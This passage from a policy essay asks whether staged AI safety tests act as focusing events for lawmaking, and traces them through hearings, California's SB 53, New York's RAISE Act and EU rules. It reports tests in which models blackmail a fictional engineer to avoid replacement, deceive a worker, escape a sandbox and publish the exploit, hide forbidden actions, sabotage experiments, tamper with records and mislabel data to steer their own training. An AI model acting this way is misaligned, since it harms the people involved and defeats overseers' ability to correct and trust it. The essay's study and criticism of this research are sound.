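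Members of Congress introduced bills against computer viruses, but none passed. The worm did more damage than the 414s had, yet it produced no comparable statute, most likely because prosecutors already had a law they could use. As with the Swiss flood of 1876, the demand for a law had largely been met. Congress rewrote the Act's provisions on damage in the 1990s partly to clarify wording that Morris's lawyers had disputed.

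### Did better evidence make better law?

*WarGames* was fiction, but Congress spent more than a year checking the problem behind it before passing a law. Members heard evidence of real intrusions and a specific legal gap, along with plenty of testimony that teenage hackers were a minor part of the problem. The resulting statute was modest, and Congress corrected its main omissions two years later. Exon's pictures were genuine, but the Senate voted before holding a hearing. His Act adapted rules written for obscene telephone calls and "dial-a-porn" services, which were a poor fit for public websites. In these two cases, checking the problem before the vote mattered more than whether the original evidence was true.

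Discrediting Rimm's study made little difference. Critics had been attacking it for seven months by the time Clinton signed the telecommunications bill, but Exon's provisions had never depended on it. An accurate count of pornographic images would not have saved the provisions in court, because the justices objected to their vague wording and the burden they placed on adults.

A law's survival is also a poor measure of the evidence behind it. American courts examine restrictions on speech strictly, but they generally don't ask whether Congress had good evidence for an ordinary criminal law. Courts struck down the indecency provisions within seventeen months. The Supreme Court didn't settle the meaning of the hacking law's disputed 1986 wording until 2021, and in the meantime people went to prison under the broad reading. Section 230 rested on the firmest evidence, a published ruling that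 its sponsors could read and reverse. It has lasted about thirty years, but politicians in both parties still argue over whether it protects online companies too much.

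## Do staged AI tests count as focusing events?

A staged AI test fits Birkland's definition of a focusing event poorly, because it has no victims and the developer decides when the public will hear about it. The results can still be alarming, as when a model threatens to expose an engineer's affair, and they suggest that greater harm is possible. Most of the best-known evidence of misbehaviour by AI models comes from the companies that build them, whereas the vivid evidence behind the first internet laws came from filmmakers, teenage hackers and a senator's friend.

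### The CAPTCHA story

An early test that became famous involved GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. According to the system card, the model tried to hire a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to block automated programs. It posed as a blind person to get the worker's help. The New York Times later reported the story in an article titled "How Could AI Destroy Humanity?"

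Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) point out in *Lessons from a Chimp* that the researcher suggested using TaskRabbit and did the web browsing, which the model couldn't do. People rarely repeat these two facts. The prompts and transcript are not public, so outsiders can't tell whether the researcher also nudged the model towards lying. The incident is also a single anecdote, with no figure for how often the model would lie in the same situation.

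### Blackmail at a fictional company

In May 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, described a more systematic test in its system card for Claude Opus 4. The model played an assistant at a fictional company and had access to emails implying that a new AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible for the replacement was having an affair. Anthropic instructed the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. The model threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead in 84 percent of runs where the emails said that the new system shared its values, and more often where they implied that it did not.

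Anthropic had designed the scenario so that the model could only blackmail the engineer or accept its replacement. When it had other options, the model strongly preferred ethical ones, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers. Anthropic described extreme actions of this kind as rare and difficult to elicit, though more common than in earlier models. The 84 percent figure is compatible with that description because it is the rate within one scenario that the testers had worked to construct. It doesn't measure how often similar scenarios arise in use.

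A month later, Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* reported similar tests of 16 models from several developers, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. In the main version, the model handled email for a fictional company, with instructions to serve American interests. It learned from the emails that the company was moving towards a more global strategy and that a new executive, Kyle Johnson, planned to replace the model that day. The emails also revealed that Johnson was having an affair. In other versions, the researchers removed the conflict over goals, the threat of replacement, or both. They ran each model 100 times in each version.

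| Model | Goal conflict and replacement | Replacement only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% | 0% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The last column shows that no model blackmailed Johnson just because it had come across his secret, so something about the threat or the conflict must have led to the blackmail in the other columns. Explicit instructions helped only partly. Telling Claude Opus 4 not to use people's personal affairs as leverage reduced its blackmail rate from 96 to 37 percent.

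In a second scenario, the model could leak a military contractor's blueprints to a competitor that shared the model's goal. All 16 models did so, at rates ranging from 4 percent of runs for Claude Sonnet 3.7 to every run for three others. A third scenario, which Anthropic called extremely contrived, let the model cancel an emergency alert while the executive was trapped in a server room. Seven of the ten models in the published results cancelled it in more than half of their runs.

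The researchers had repeatedly rewritten the prompts to make two Claude models more likely to misbehave. For example, they added hints that colleagues had already failed to change Johnson's mind and that the board could not be reached. The absolute rates therefore depend heavily on how much the researchers tuned the prompts, and comparisons between companies are unreliable because they did not tune them for other developers' models.

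### Mythos Preview and the sandwich

Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview because of the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published on April 7, described a test in which a simulated user asked an early version to escape from its sandbox and send a message to the researcher in charge. The model did both, and the researcher received the unexpected email while eating a sandwich in a park. Without being asked, the model then posted details of its exploit on several obscure but public websites.

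The escape was part of a staged test, since the user had asked for it. The posting was technically a test breach because the websites were real systems outside the test, though Anthropic did not report that it harmed anyone.

Many of the other incidents came from use inside Anthropic rather than from tests. In fewer than 0.001 percent of interactions, early versions of the model did things they appeared to recognise as forbidden and then tried to hide them. During training, the model got around network restrictions in about 0.01 percent of episodes. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, and all the severe ones involved earlier versions. These rates are not directly comparable with the 84 percent for Claude Opus 4, because they cover a large amount of varied work, while the 84 percent comes from a dilemma that testers set up.

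Before letting staff use Mythos Preview widely, Anthropic spent 24 hours testing it for misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what its developers intend. Those tests missed the most worrying behaviour, which the company found only by monitoring the model in use.

### How newer models score

In May 2026, Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reported that every Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5 had a perfect score on the blackmail test. This could mean the company had made its models safer in general, or only that it had taught them to pass this test.

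There is some evidence for both. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a longer account of the same work, reports that Anthropic trained two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on scenarios resembling the test. In the paper's experiments, this kind of training made misbehaviour less common in the test but did not improve results on a broader set of checks. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone, but in situations very different from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on such scenarios.

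Other training methods generalised better. Training on conversations in which a user asks for advice about an ethical dilemma reduced misbehaviour in the blackmail test and on the broader checks, even though those conversations look nothing like the test. The perfect scores of later models are therefore more reassuring than those of the two models that were trained on scenarios similar to the test, but they are not conclusive. The test has been public since June 2025, so newer models' training data may include descriptions of it.

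New scenarios also keep revealing new failures. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) ran newer models from six developers 20 times each in scenarios of this kind. In one, managers had overruled an AI research agent's objection to an experiment. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid the interference in 11 of those 19. Claude Opus 4.8 interfered in five but told the team each time. In another, a startup founder wanted to hide a suspicious payment to himself. DeepSeek V4 tampered with the company's records in all 20 runs, GPT-5.5 in 13, Claude Opus 4.8 in one and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none.

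With only 20 runs, a model that scores zero could still have a true rate of up to about 16 percent. The researchers also advise against using the results to rank models, because they developed each scenario by trying it on some models and not others. The system card for Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, put that model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.8 in tests of its behaviour.

### Apes, actors and early warnings

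Summerfield and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute compare this research to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach sign language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan, and researchers took this as evidence of real language. The psychologist Herbert Terrace later recorded every session with his own chimpanzee, Nim, and counted the signs. He found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting Nim, and funding for the field collapsed after he published.

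Summerfield and colleagues see the same weaknesses in studies of AI "scheming", in which a model supposedly pursues its own goals in secret. They criticize these studies for relying on striking anecdotes, lacking control conditions, and describing models as if they had intentions. They also think the alarm often comes from the test's cover story. A model told to recommend one dessert might waver if it then learns that another is better. Nobody would worry about that, but if the conflicting instructions are to finish a task and to shut down, the same wavering looks like resistance to human control.

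The complaint about anecdotes applies to the CAPTCHA story, but much less to the June 2025 study, which reported rates and had a control version. The dessert example doesn't fit that study well either, because in the version with only a threat of replacement, nobody had given the model a goal that conflicted with being replaced.

The objection that the scenarios were contrived is harder to answer. Anthropic conceded that it had forced models to choose between failure and harm, and that placing details of the affair so close to news of the planned replacement might have suggested blackmail to them. Summerfield and colleagues compare a model to an actor who can play a gangster convincingly without being one. Anthropic researchers have since moved some way towards this view. Kutasov and colleagues think that Claude treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and fell back on what it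 had learned about AI characters from science fiction. It misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. But a model playing a part could still do damage if it had access to a real email account.

Models may also recognise that they are in a test. Anthropic told Claude Opus 4 that it was either in an evaluation or in real use, and asked it to decide which before acting. In about 324 of 500 runs, the model wrote that it was in an evaluation, and it blackmailed in about 21 of those. It wrote that the situation was real in about 107 runs, and blackmailed in about 59 of those. This is evidence against the idea that models misbehave only because they recognise that nothing is at stake. It doesn't prove that they would behave worse in real use, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect what drives its behaviour. Raising the question also greatly reduced blackmail.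 Even if the model blackmailed in every run where it reached no conclusion, the overall rate was below 30 percent, far lower than when nobody mentioned an evaluation.

Test recognition remains a problem for newer models. Anthropic examined Mythos Preview's internal workings and found signs that, in about 29 percent of transcripts from the company's main behavioural tests, the model considered whether it was being tested without writing it down. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment more often than any other model, and it also wrote most often that it might be in an evaluation.

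Defenders of staged tests reply that the tests are meant to find failures before they happen to anyone. In June 2025 Anthropic knew of no cases of such behaviour in real use and did not expect it to be common, but it argued that unusual situations become more likely as companies give AI agents more work and more access. Lynch and colleagues describe their results as "early warning signs" and cite a real incident in which an autonomous agent published a personal attack on a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a software library, to pressure him into accepting its code after he had rejected it. One incident can't establish a rate either, but it makes the blackmail scenario harder to dismiss as fiction.

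Both sides have a point, because they are mostly answering different questions. A contrived scenario can show that a model is capable of blackmail and that its safety training does not reliably prevent it, which is useful to know before giving the model access to email. Researchers would need evidence from ordinary use, such as Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos Preview, to estimate how often blackmail would happen. Summerfield and colleagues accept that anecdotes can highlight worst cases, but they object to treating high stakes as a reason to relax standards of evidence. If alarming claims turn out to be wrong, people may start to ignore well-supported ones too.

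Researchers can design better experiments and still search for rare failures. Lynch and colleagues asked models to judge transcripts in which another model had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, so the correct label was always "non-compliant". When told that this label would be used to train future models not to refuse, Mythos Preview gave the wrong label about 86 percent of the time. When the researchers reversed the stated consequences but kept the same transcripts, the figure fell to 17 percent, so the stated consequences must have made the difference. However, the researchers chose refusals that Claude models tend to sympathise with, so the 86 percent isn't a general error rate.

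### How 84 percent lost its conditions

Most people who heard about the blackmail test never opened the 120-page system card. News reports in May 2025 varied widely in how much they included about the test's conditions. eWeek's *New AI Model Threatens Blackmail After Implication It Might Be Replaced* reported that the testers had left the model no other way to improve its chances of survival. Fortune (2025) explained that the scenario was fictional, but also wrote that the model "often resorts to blackmail when threatened with being replaced", which sounds like a general habit.

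Headlines left out more detail. PC Gamer's *Anthropic says its Claude AI will resort to blackmail* put "84% of rollouts" in its headline without mentioning that these were runs of a single scenario. Ynetnews' *Claude Opus 4 AI tried to blackmail its creators* described the target as the model's real makers, when it was a fictional engineer. A reader who saw only these headlines could reasonably conclude that Claude blackmails most people who try to switch it off.

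News outlets also repeated the 96 percent figure from the June study without some of its context. VentureBeat reported that leading models blackmailed between 65 and 96 percent of the time when they had both motives. That range leaves out five of the 16 models, which blackmailed between 0 and 51 percent of the time. Fortune was more careful this time, and noted that the models would normally refuse harmful requests. When Anthropic announced its perfect scores in 2026, it too repeated that earlier models had blackmailed "up to 96% of the time". It said the dilemmas were fictional but didn't mention that the prompts had been tuned or that the models lacked alternatives.

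Coverage also drops the caveats from good news. heise online's *Anthropic finds answer* described the problem as "now considered solved" because of the perfect scores, although Anthropic had written in the same announcement that fully aligning highly intelligent models remained unsolved. Coverage sometimes changes the events as well. Vellum's *Everything You Need to Know About Claude Mythos*, a software company's blog post, turned the email that reached a researcher in a park into an email asking a park's office to reserve space for an event.

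### Birkland's criteria, one by one

A focusing event has to be sudden, and in the blackmail case only the publication was. The system card came out on a particular day, and the story was new to almost everyone who read it. But Anthropic had been testing Claude Opus 4 throughout the later stages of its training. A result that researchers piece together from hundreds of runs is more like a new statistic than a sudden event such as an explosion.

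A focusing event also has to be relatively rare, and each report of a staged AI failure stands out less as such reports become more routine. A story about a model that blackmails an engineer was unusual in 2025. But Anthropic planned to repeat such assessments for major new models, and by the summer of 2026 Lynch and colleagues could report four kinds of failure in one post.

Staged tests cause no harm, so they can count as focusing events only by revealing the possibility of greater harm. Near misses such as Three Mile Island qualify in the same way, but there a real reactor partly melted down. Kyle Johnson is fictional, so he was never in danger. Serious researchers disagree about whether contrived scenarios like his point to a real danger, so a company or legislator who wants to play down the test can cite some of them.

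Staged tests have the most difficulty meeting the requirement that the harm fall on a definable area or community. An AI agent with access to email could threaten almost anyone who has a secret, so no particular group has much reason to organise. Families of the Colgan passengers lobbied Congress after the crash near Buffalo, but the blackmail test left no survivors or relatives who could do the same.

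Finally, policymakers and the public must learn of the event at almost the same time. They usually do, because both find out when the developer publishes. Some officials may learn earlier, since Anthropic let government organisations test Mythos Preview before it published the system card. The developer always knows first. Anthropic's staff began using an early version of the model on February 24, 2026, six weeks before the system card came out. Unlike an oil company whose tanker has run aground, Anthropic had time before publication to investigate, retrain the model and decide how to explain what had happened.

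Staged tests meet Birkland's requirement that the public and policymakers learn of an event at about the same time, and they meet his requirement of potential harm if one accepts that the scenarios are informative. They are only partly sudden and rare, and they don't threaten a definable community. Kingdon's looser notion, which Birkland considers too broad, would easily cover the blackmail test as a symbol that caught on, but it would obscure an important difference between a published result and a disaster. A staged test is closer to one of Kingdon's indicators, though far more memorable than most statistics. Several in quick succession could still put the problem on the agenda.

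### What changes with a test breach

A test breach happens at a particular moment, on somebody's systems. The owner may discover it before the developer does, and can report it to the police, the press or Congress. The breach is also much harder to dismiss as fiction, although people can still argue about whether the model was pursuing its own goal or following its instructions too zealously.

An AI test incident does not become a focusing event just because it reaches a real system. Mythos Preview's posts appeared on real websites, but the public learned about them from Anthropic, on a date Anthropic chose, in a system card of more than 200 pages. When OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face, there was an identifiable victim outside OpenAI's control. There was also a community with a stake in the breach, the developers who store their models and data on Hugging Face, which a staged test lacks.

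## Have staged tests left a trace in hearings and statutes?

Lawmakers had more than three years to respond to staged tests before OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face. The story of GPT-4 and the CAPTCHA came out in March 2023, and Anthropic's blackmail test in May 2025. By June 2026, a congressman had asked about the blackmail test at a hearing, committee staff had described it to California legislators, and California had enacted a clause that makes little sense unless its drafters had staged tests in mind. There is no public sign that a test changed anyone's vote.

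### Four kinds of evidence

The weakest evidence that a test influenced lawmaking is a lawmaker mentioning it in a hearing or speech. This shows that the lawmaker has heard of the test, but it does not commit anyone to act.

The evidence is better when a bill's sponsor cites a test as the reason the law is needed, much as the House report on the first federal hacking law cited *WarGames*. But sponsors can choose that reason after they have settled on the bill, as Kefauver did with thalidomide.

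A trace in a bill's text, such as a definition or exemption that drafters would have had little reason to write without the tests, is harder to dismiss. But the same bill might have passed without those words. The strongest evidence is a vote or amendment that changed because of a test. Senator Exon's blue folder of pictures seems to have had this kind of effect in 1995.

All four depend on public records. A private briefing could persuade a senator without anyone writing it down, so a vote could have changed even though there is no evidence that one did.

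### What officials noticed before the blackmail test

The best baseline is *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses* (Schiff, 2023), which applied Kingdon's framework to 63 AI strategy documents that the US government published between 2016 and 2020. Schiff, a political scientist, hand-coded about 2,300 pages, recording each event or indicator that officials used to explain why AI mattered.

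Of the study's 63 documents, 40 mentioned at least one event of what Schiff calls a traditional type, such as a technical advance, a computer beating people at a game, or a move by a rival country. Only 10 mentioned a scandal, disaster or protest, and nearly 96 percent of all the mentions were traditional. The "minimal attention" reported in the study's summary applies only to focusing events that raise social and ethical concerns. Self-driving car crashes and wrongful arrests based on facial recognition had been in the news, but the documents mentioned very few of them.

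Schiff used a much looser definition of an event than Birkland would, and many of the events were neither sudden nor harmful. One person did all the coding. Most of the documents came from executive agencies, which may be less inclined than legislators to dwell on scandals. Still, the result suggests that US officials entered the 2020s thinking of AI mainly as a race to win, so a test showing that a model could misbehave had to compete with that view.

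State governments were no more concerned about models acting on their own. In *Regulating AI*, Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) examined reports from 18 state AI committees, nearly all published between 2023 and 2025. None discussed the risk of an AI system pursuing its own goals or conflicting with human ones, while 48 percent of the research documents used for comparison did. The comparison is uneven because those documents were catalogues of AI risks, while the committees had broader jobs, such as helping agencies adopt AI. Most of the reports also came out before the blackmail test, so they can't show whether the test made a difference.

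### A question at a hearing on China

The blackmail test reached Congress within about five weeks. On June 25, 2025, the House Select Committee on China held a hearing called "Algorithms and Authoritarians: Why U.S. AI Must Lead". The committee's notice, *Chairman Moolenaar Calls Hearing on Securing America's Edge* (2025), said the hearing would examine how America could outpace authoritarian governments in AI, but did not mention tests of American models.

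One of the three witnesses was Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. In *Testimony of Jack Clark*, Clark (2025) mainly argued that the United States could win the race to build powerful AI and also had to "get safety right". According to *Congress Asks Better Questions*, blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on the video, Clark brought up the blackmail findings in his opening statement.

Representative Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, later asked whether he should worry about an AI using his bank information against him. Clark said no, pointing out that Anthropic publishes such research. He argued for more of it and for close study of Chinese models. Dunn also asked about research on "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until something triggers hidden behaviour. Clark said safety testing could help. "I'm not sure I feel a lot better," Dunn replied, then asked another witness about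 strategic mistakes Congress might make.

Dunn's question only mentioned the test. The company that ran the test had raised it with the committee first, so his interest doesn't show that the story had spread through Congress on its own. Still, he understood the test well enough to raise a worry about his own bank account, and the answer didn't satisfy him. At the same hearing, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi promoted a planned bill to require that very advanced AI be aligned with human values. He supported his case with a film clip of a supposed rogue AI army, which he said came from *The Matrix*, though Mowshowitz says it didn't.

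Real misuse of Anthropic's models got a stronger response than the blackmail test. In November 2025 the company disclosed that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used Claude to automate much of an espionage campaign. On November 26 the House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) cited the disclosure in a letter asking Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to testify. Anthropic's Logan Graham appeared on December 17 and listed the espionage campaign as a subject of the testimony in a form filed with the committee (Graham, 2025). The committee was already looking into AI and hacking, but the campaign was a reason for inviting Anthropic, whereas the blackmail test came up at a hearing called for something else.

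### Amodei's essay and the ten-year freeze

On May 22, 2025, the day Anthropic published the blackmail result, the House passed a large tax and spending bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most laws on AI for ten years. On June 5 *The New York Times* published an essay by Amodei that opened with the blackmail test and mentioned worrying findings about other companies' models. Amodei called the freeze on state enforcement too blunt and wanted a federal law that would require AI developers to publish how they test for serious risks and could then replace state rules. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the freeze from the bill.

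The people who defeated the freeze mostly gave reasons other than the test, though the timing suggests it influenced them. Forty state attorneys general from both parties had objected in May, before the test was public, and seventeen Republican governors joined them in late June. They were defending their states' right to pass laws. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, who had voted for the House bill, said she had not known it contained the freeze and would have voted no on the same grounds.

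Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee made the decisive break. She had agreed on a five-year version of the freeze, with exceptions, with Senator Ted Cruz, its main advocate in the Senate, but withdrew her support the day before the vote. She cited concerns about children's safety online and protection for performers, whose voices Tennessee had protected from AI imitation in 2024. The final margin exaggerates the opposition because Cruz himself voted to remove the freeze once it was clearly lost.

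The essay is weaker evidence than Dunn's question. Amodei was an advocate, not a lawmaker, and his use of the test shows only that he expected it to persuade people. It may have helped. At the June hearing, Representative Darin LaHood asked Clark about the freeze, and Clark warned that a freeze without a federal framework would leave a vacuum if something went wrong. But the coalition against the freeze would have looked much the same if Anthropic had never run the test.

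### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

Among bills in Congress, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* has the clearest trace of staged tests in its text. Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced it on September 29, 2025. It would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Developers would have to take part before releasing such a model, and hand over its code, training data and internal parameters on request. Developers that didn't comply would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day.

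The programme would estimate how likely each model is to cause an "adverse AI incident". The term covers threats to critical infrastructure, use as a weapon by foreign adversaries, and serious damage to civil liberties, competition and jobs. It also covers two categories that sound much like the staged tests. The first is "scheming behavior", in which an AI system deceives its designers or operators, for instance by hiding its abilities or trying to subvert a shutdown mechanism. The second is a "loss-of-control scenario", which is defined so broadly that it includes any system that behaves contrary to its instructions. Attempts also count as incidents under the definition.

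The drafters of a Senate bill evidently took the term "scheming" from AI safety research. A December 2024 study that tested whether models would scheme, for example by copying themselves to avoid replacement, had made the term widely known. The bill's definition of scheming doesn't exempt behaviour during tests, but it doesn't need to, because the bill doesn't require anyone to report incidents. The definition is used to tell government testers what to look for, and staged tests would be one of their main tools.

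The bill gives much less indication of where these worries came from. It contains no factual findings, only a general statement that AI brings "opportunities and significant risks". The announcement from Senator Hawley's office, *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), refers to national security, civil liberties and labour protections. Blumenthal's statement, as PYMNTS reported it, concerned threats to infrastructure, labour markets and civil liberties. A week and a half later, Hawley was still complaining mainly about AI companies that "do whatever they want", according to Roll Call's *AI rush prompts raft of guardrail proposals* (2025). So the research left a trace in the bill's text, but in these statements the sponsors did not cite a test as their reason for introducing it.

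Their interest in regulation also predates the blackmail test. Both took part in the hearing recorded in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2023), and that September they proposed licensing for advanced AI models and an independent body to oversee them. The 2025 bill reworked an existing idea, as Kingdon would have predicted.

The bill has also not advanced. Legisletter's *S. 2938* lists no action after the Senate sent the bill to the Commerce Committee the day it was introduced. Cruz chairs that committee and favours light regulation.

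Another of Hawley's AI bills did far better. The GUARD Act would ban AI companions for minors and punish companies whose chatbots encourage children to harm themselves. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it 22 to 0 on April 30, 2026, while parents whose children had died or harmed themselves watched, according to his office's *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026). Fox News' *Hawley champions GUARD Act* credited the families' testimony for the result. The comparison isn't clean, since a different committee handled each bill and protecting children is popular with both parties. But Birkland's work would lead us to expect this difference, because the GUARD Act had real victims whose families could be in the room.

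### California asks for evidence

California came closest to regulating the behaviour seen in staged tests. In 2024 its legislature passed Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, which would have required developers to take precautions against catastrophic harm and banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. In his veto message, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) reprints, he agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, but said that any solution had to rest on "empirical evidence and science". He then asked a group of experts to provide that evidence.

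Their report came out in June 2025, and in July Wiener rewrote another bill, SB 53, to follow it. Evidence of dangerous behaviour mattered more after the veto, because anyone who wanted a law now had to answer the governor's objection. Staged tests provided some of the only evidence available on whether people could lose control of an AI model.

The committee's staff described four tests in both analyses of the bill they wrote for members before hearings in July and September 2025: GPT-4's attempt to get past the CAPTCHA, a model that copied itself over its planned replacement, models that cheated at chess by hacking their opponent, and the blackmail test, which the staff called "even more troubling". They noted that all this happened in research settings and that experts disagreed about the danger. They did not mention the blackmail rate, that the blackmail scenario left the model little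 choice, or that a researcher had suggested the website in the CAPTCHA test.

The staff changed one detail between the two versions of their analysis. In July they wrote that the model "blackmailed the engineer", and by September they had changed this to "indicated an intent to blackmail" him. The second wording is a little more careful, but they didn't mention in either version that the engineer was fictional.

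A staff analysis is stronger evidence than a passing question, because members receive it as part of the case for a bill they are about to vote on. It still isn't a reason given by the sponsor. Senator Wiener's statement in the July analysis relied on the experts' report, quoting its warning about hacking, biological attacks and "loss of control". *What They Are Saying*, a press release from his office, also presents the bill as enacting the experts' recommendations. The tests may have reached Wiener through the experts, since their report warned that capable systems "may develop deceptive behaviors to achieve their objectives". In that case, the tests would have influenced the bill slowly, by adding to a body of research, rather than suddenly, as a focusing event does.

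The votes don't show any influence from the tests either. The Senate voted 37 to 0 for SB 53 in May, but that version dealt mainly with whistleblowers and public computing power. In the later amendments that staff explained, Wiener made concessions to opponents by dropping independent audits, cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and narrowing the list of incidents that companies must report.

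### The deception clause

SB 53, which Newsom signed on September 29, 2025, requires developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell the authorities within 24 hours. A model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring counts as a critical safety incident only if it happens "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

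The exemption for tests designed to make a model deceive its developer is the best evidence that staged tests influenced a statute. SB 1047 had no category for deception. By July 2025 its successor had one, and the exemption would be pointless if developers were not running such tests. Nothing ties the clause to a particular test, and the December 2024 study of scheming could have influenced it as much as the blackmail result did.

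The best-known examples of AI misbehaviour would not be reportable under the law they helped to inspire. Anthropic designed the blackmail scenario to see whether Claude would misbehave, so the exemption would probably cover it. The CAPTCHA story would not be reportable because GPT-4 deceived a TaskRabbit worker rather than OpenAI.

Drafters had good reasons to leave staged tests out of reporting requirements. Anthropic ran its blackmail scenario hundreds of times, and if every failure had to be reported, the few that mattered would be hard to find. A duty to report would also burden the companies that test most, while a developer that never looked for deception would have nothing to report. NASA's reporting system for pilots avoids a similar problem by protecting people who report their own mistakes. The public may still learn some of the results, because SB 53 separately requires large developers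 to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a model.

The exemption covers only deception that an evaluation was designed to elicit. It doesn't cover deception during ordinary work, and it shouldn't cover a model that tricks its developer during a test of, say, its skill at chemistry. Early versions of Claude Mythos Preview, for example, did forbidden things inside Anthropic and tried to hide them, though nobody had set up a test to make them do it. Anthropic would still have had to decide whether those cases materially increased catastrophic risk, and most developers will probably conclude that a single episode doesn't.

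The September amendments created a larger gap. The July version required developers to report any theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and any loss of control over a model that caused death, injury or damage to property. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, an online summary of the law, notes that both now count only if they cause "death or bodily injury". The remaining category, harm from a catastrophic risk, has a threshold of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage. Deception is therefore the only kind of near miss that developers must report. If a model under test broke into another company's computers without deceiving its own developer or hurting anyone, the July version could have required a report, but the final law would require one only if the damage exceeded $1 billion.

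Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) describes SB 53 as what was politically acceptable in California, without the vetoed bill's stricter parts. That seems right, and it applies to the incident definition as well as the audits.

### New York kept the older definition, briefly

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, three weeks after the blackmail test became public. In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stricter rules, preferred the RAISE Act to California's law because RAISE would have required reasonable safeguards and barred the release of models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks.

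The bill dates from March 2025, and its definition of a safety incident closely follows the one in SB 1047, which weakens the case for the link with the test that the timing suggests. Both bills cover a model that acts on its own "other than at the request of a user", as well as stolen weights and failed controls, if the event shows an increased risk of mass casualties or enormous damage.

| Bill | Can an incident count if nobody is harmed? | How it treats staged tests | Deadline for reporting |
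|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Yes, if it demonstrably increases the risk of critical harm | No exemption | 72 hours |
| SB 53, July 2025 version | Yes, for stolen weights and deception | Exempts deception in tests designed to elicit it | 15 days |
| SB 53, as signed | Only for deception that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Same exemption | 15 days |
| RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | Yes, if it gives demonstrable evidence of increased risk | No exemption | 72 hours |
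| Hawley–Blumenthal bill (2025) | Yes, including attempts | Government testers would look for incidents | None |

SB 1047 and the RAISE Act have no exemption for tests, but a developer could probably argue successfully that they don't cover the blackmail result, because threatening a fictional engineer is no evidence of an increased risk of mass casualties. A model that escaped its sandbox would be a much stronger case for reporting.

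Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to bring it much closer to California's SB 53, though New York kept its 72-hour deadline. There is no evidence in the bill's history that the blackmail test affected it. Its drafters had borrowed most of their incident definition from a 2024 bill, and the later changes made it more like SB 53.

### Europe's code of practice

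The European Union had similar concerns before the blackmail test. Its AI Act already required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and in July 2025 independent experts finished a voluntary code of practice explaining how to comply. Under the code, developers must assess risks including loss of control, and guard against models that deceive their evaluators, for example by deliberately doing badly on a test of dangerous abilities.

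The code handles test results and incidents separately. Developers describe their evaluations in a report to the EU's AI Office before releasing a model, but they generally have to report a serious incident only if it caused actual harm, such as a death or damage to critical infrastructure. One exception is a model copying its own weights out of the developer's control, which the developer should report within five days.

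Like the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, these provisions reflect research on deceptive models. They can't be a response to the blackmail test, because the first draft, published in November 2024 before the test, already listed loss of control and a tendency to deceive. The European drafters had been asked to cover every serious risk from these models, so they had reason to include such behaviour even without a widely reported test.

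## What did Congress do after OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face?

On July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, members of the House introduced two bills to regulate the most powerful AI models. The sponsors had been working on both before the breach became public, so the timing doesn't show that the breach prompted them. The sponsors of one, the AI Kill Switch Act, cited the breach as a reason to pass it, but the bill exempts incidents during testing and might not have covered the breach. The breach had a clearer effect over the next two months, when committee leaders from both parties and 15 state attorneys general demanded answers from OpenAI.

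### Three disclosures in two weeks

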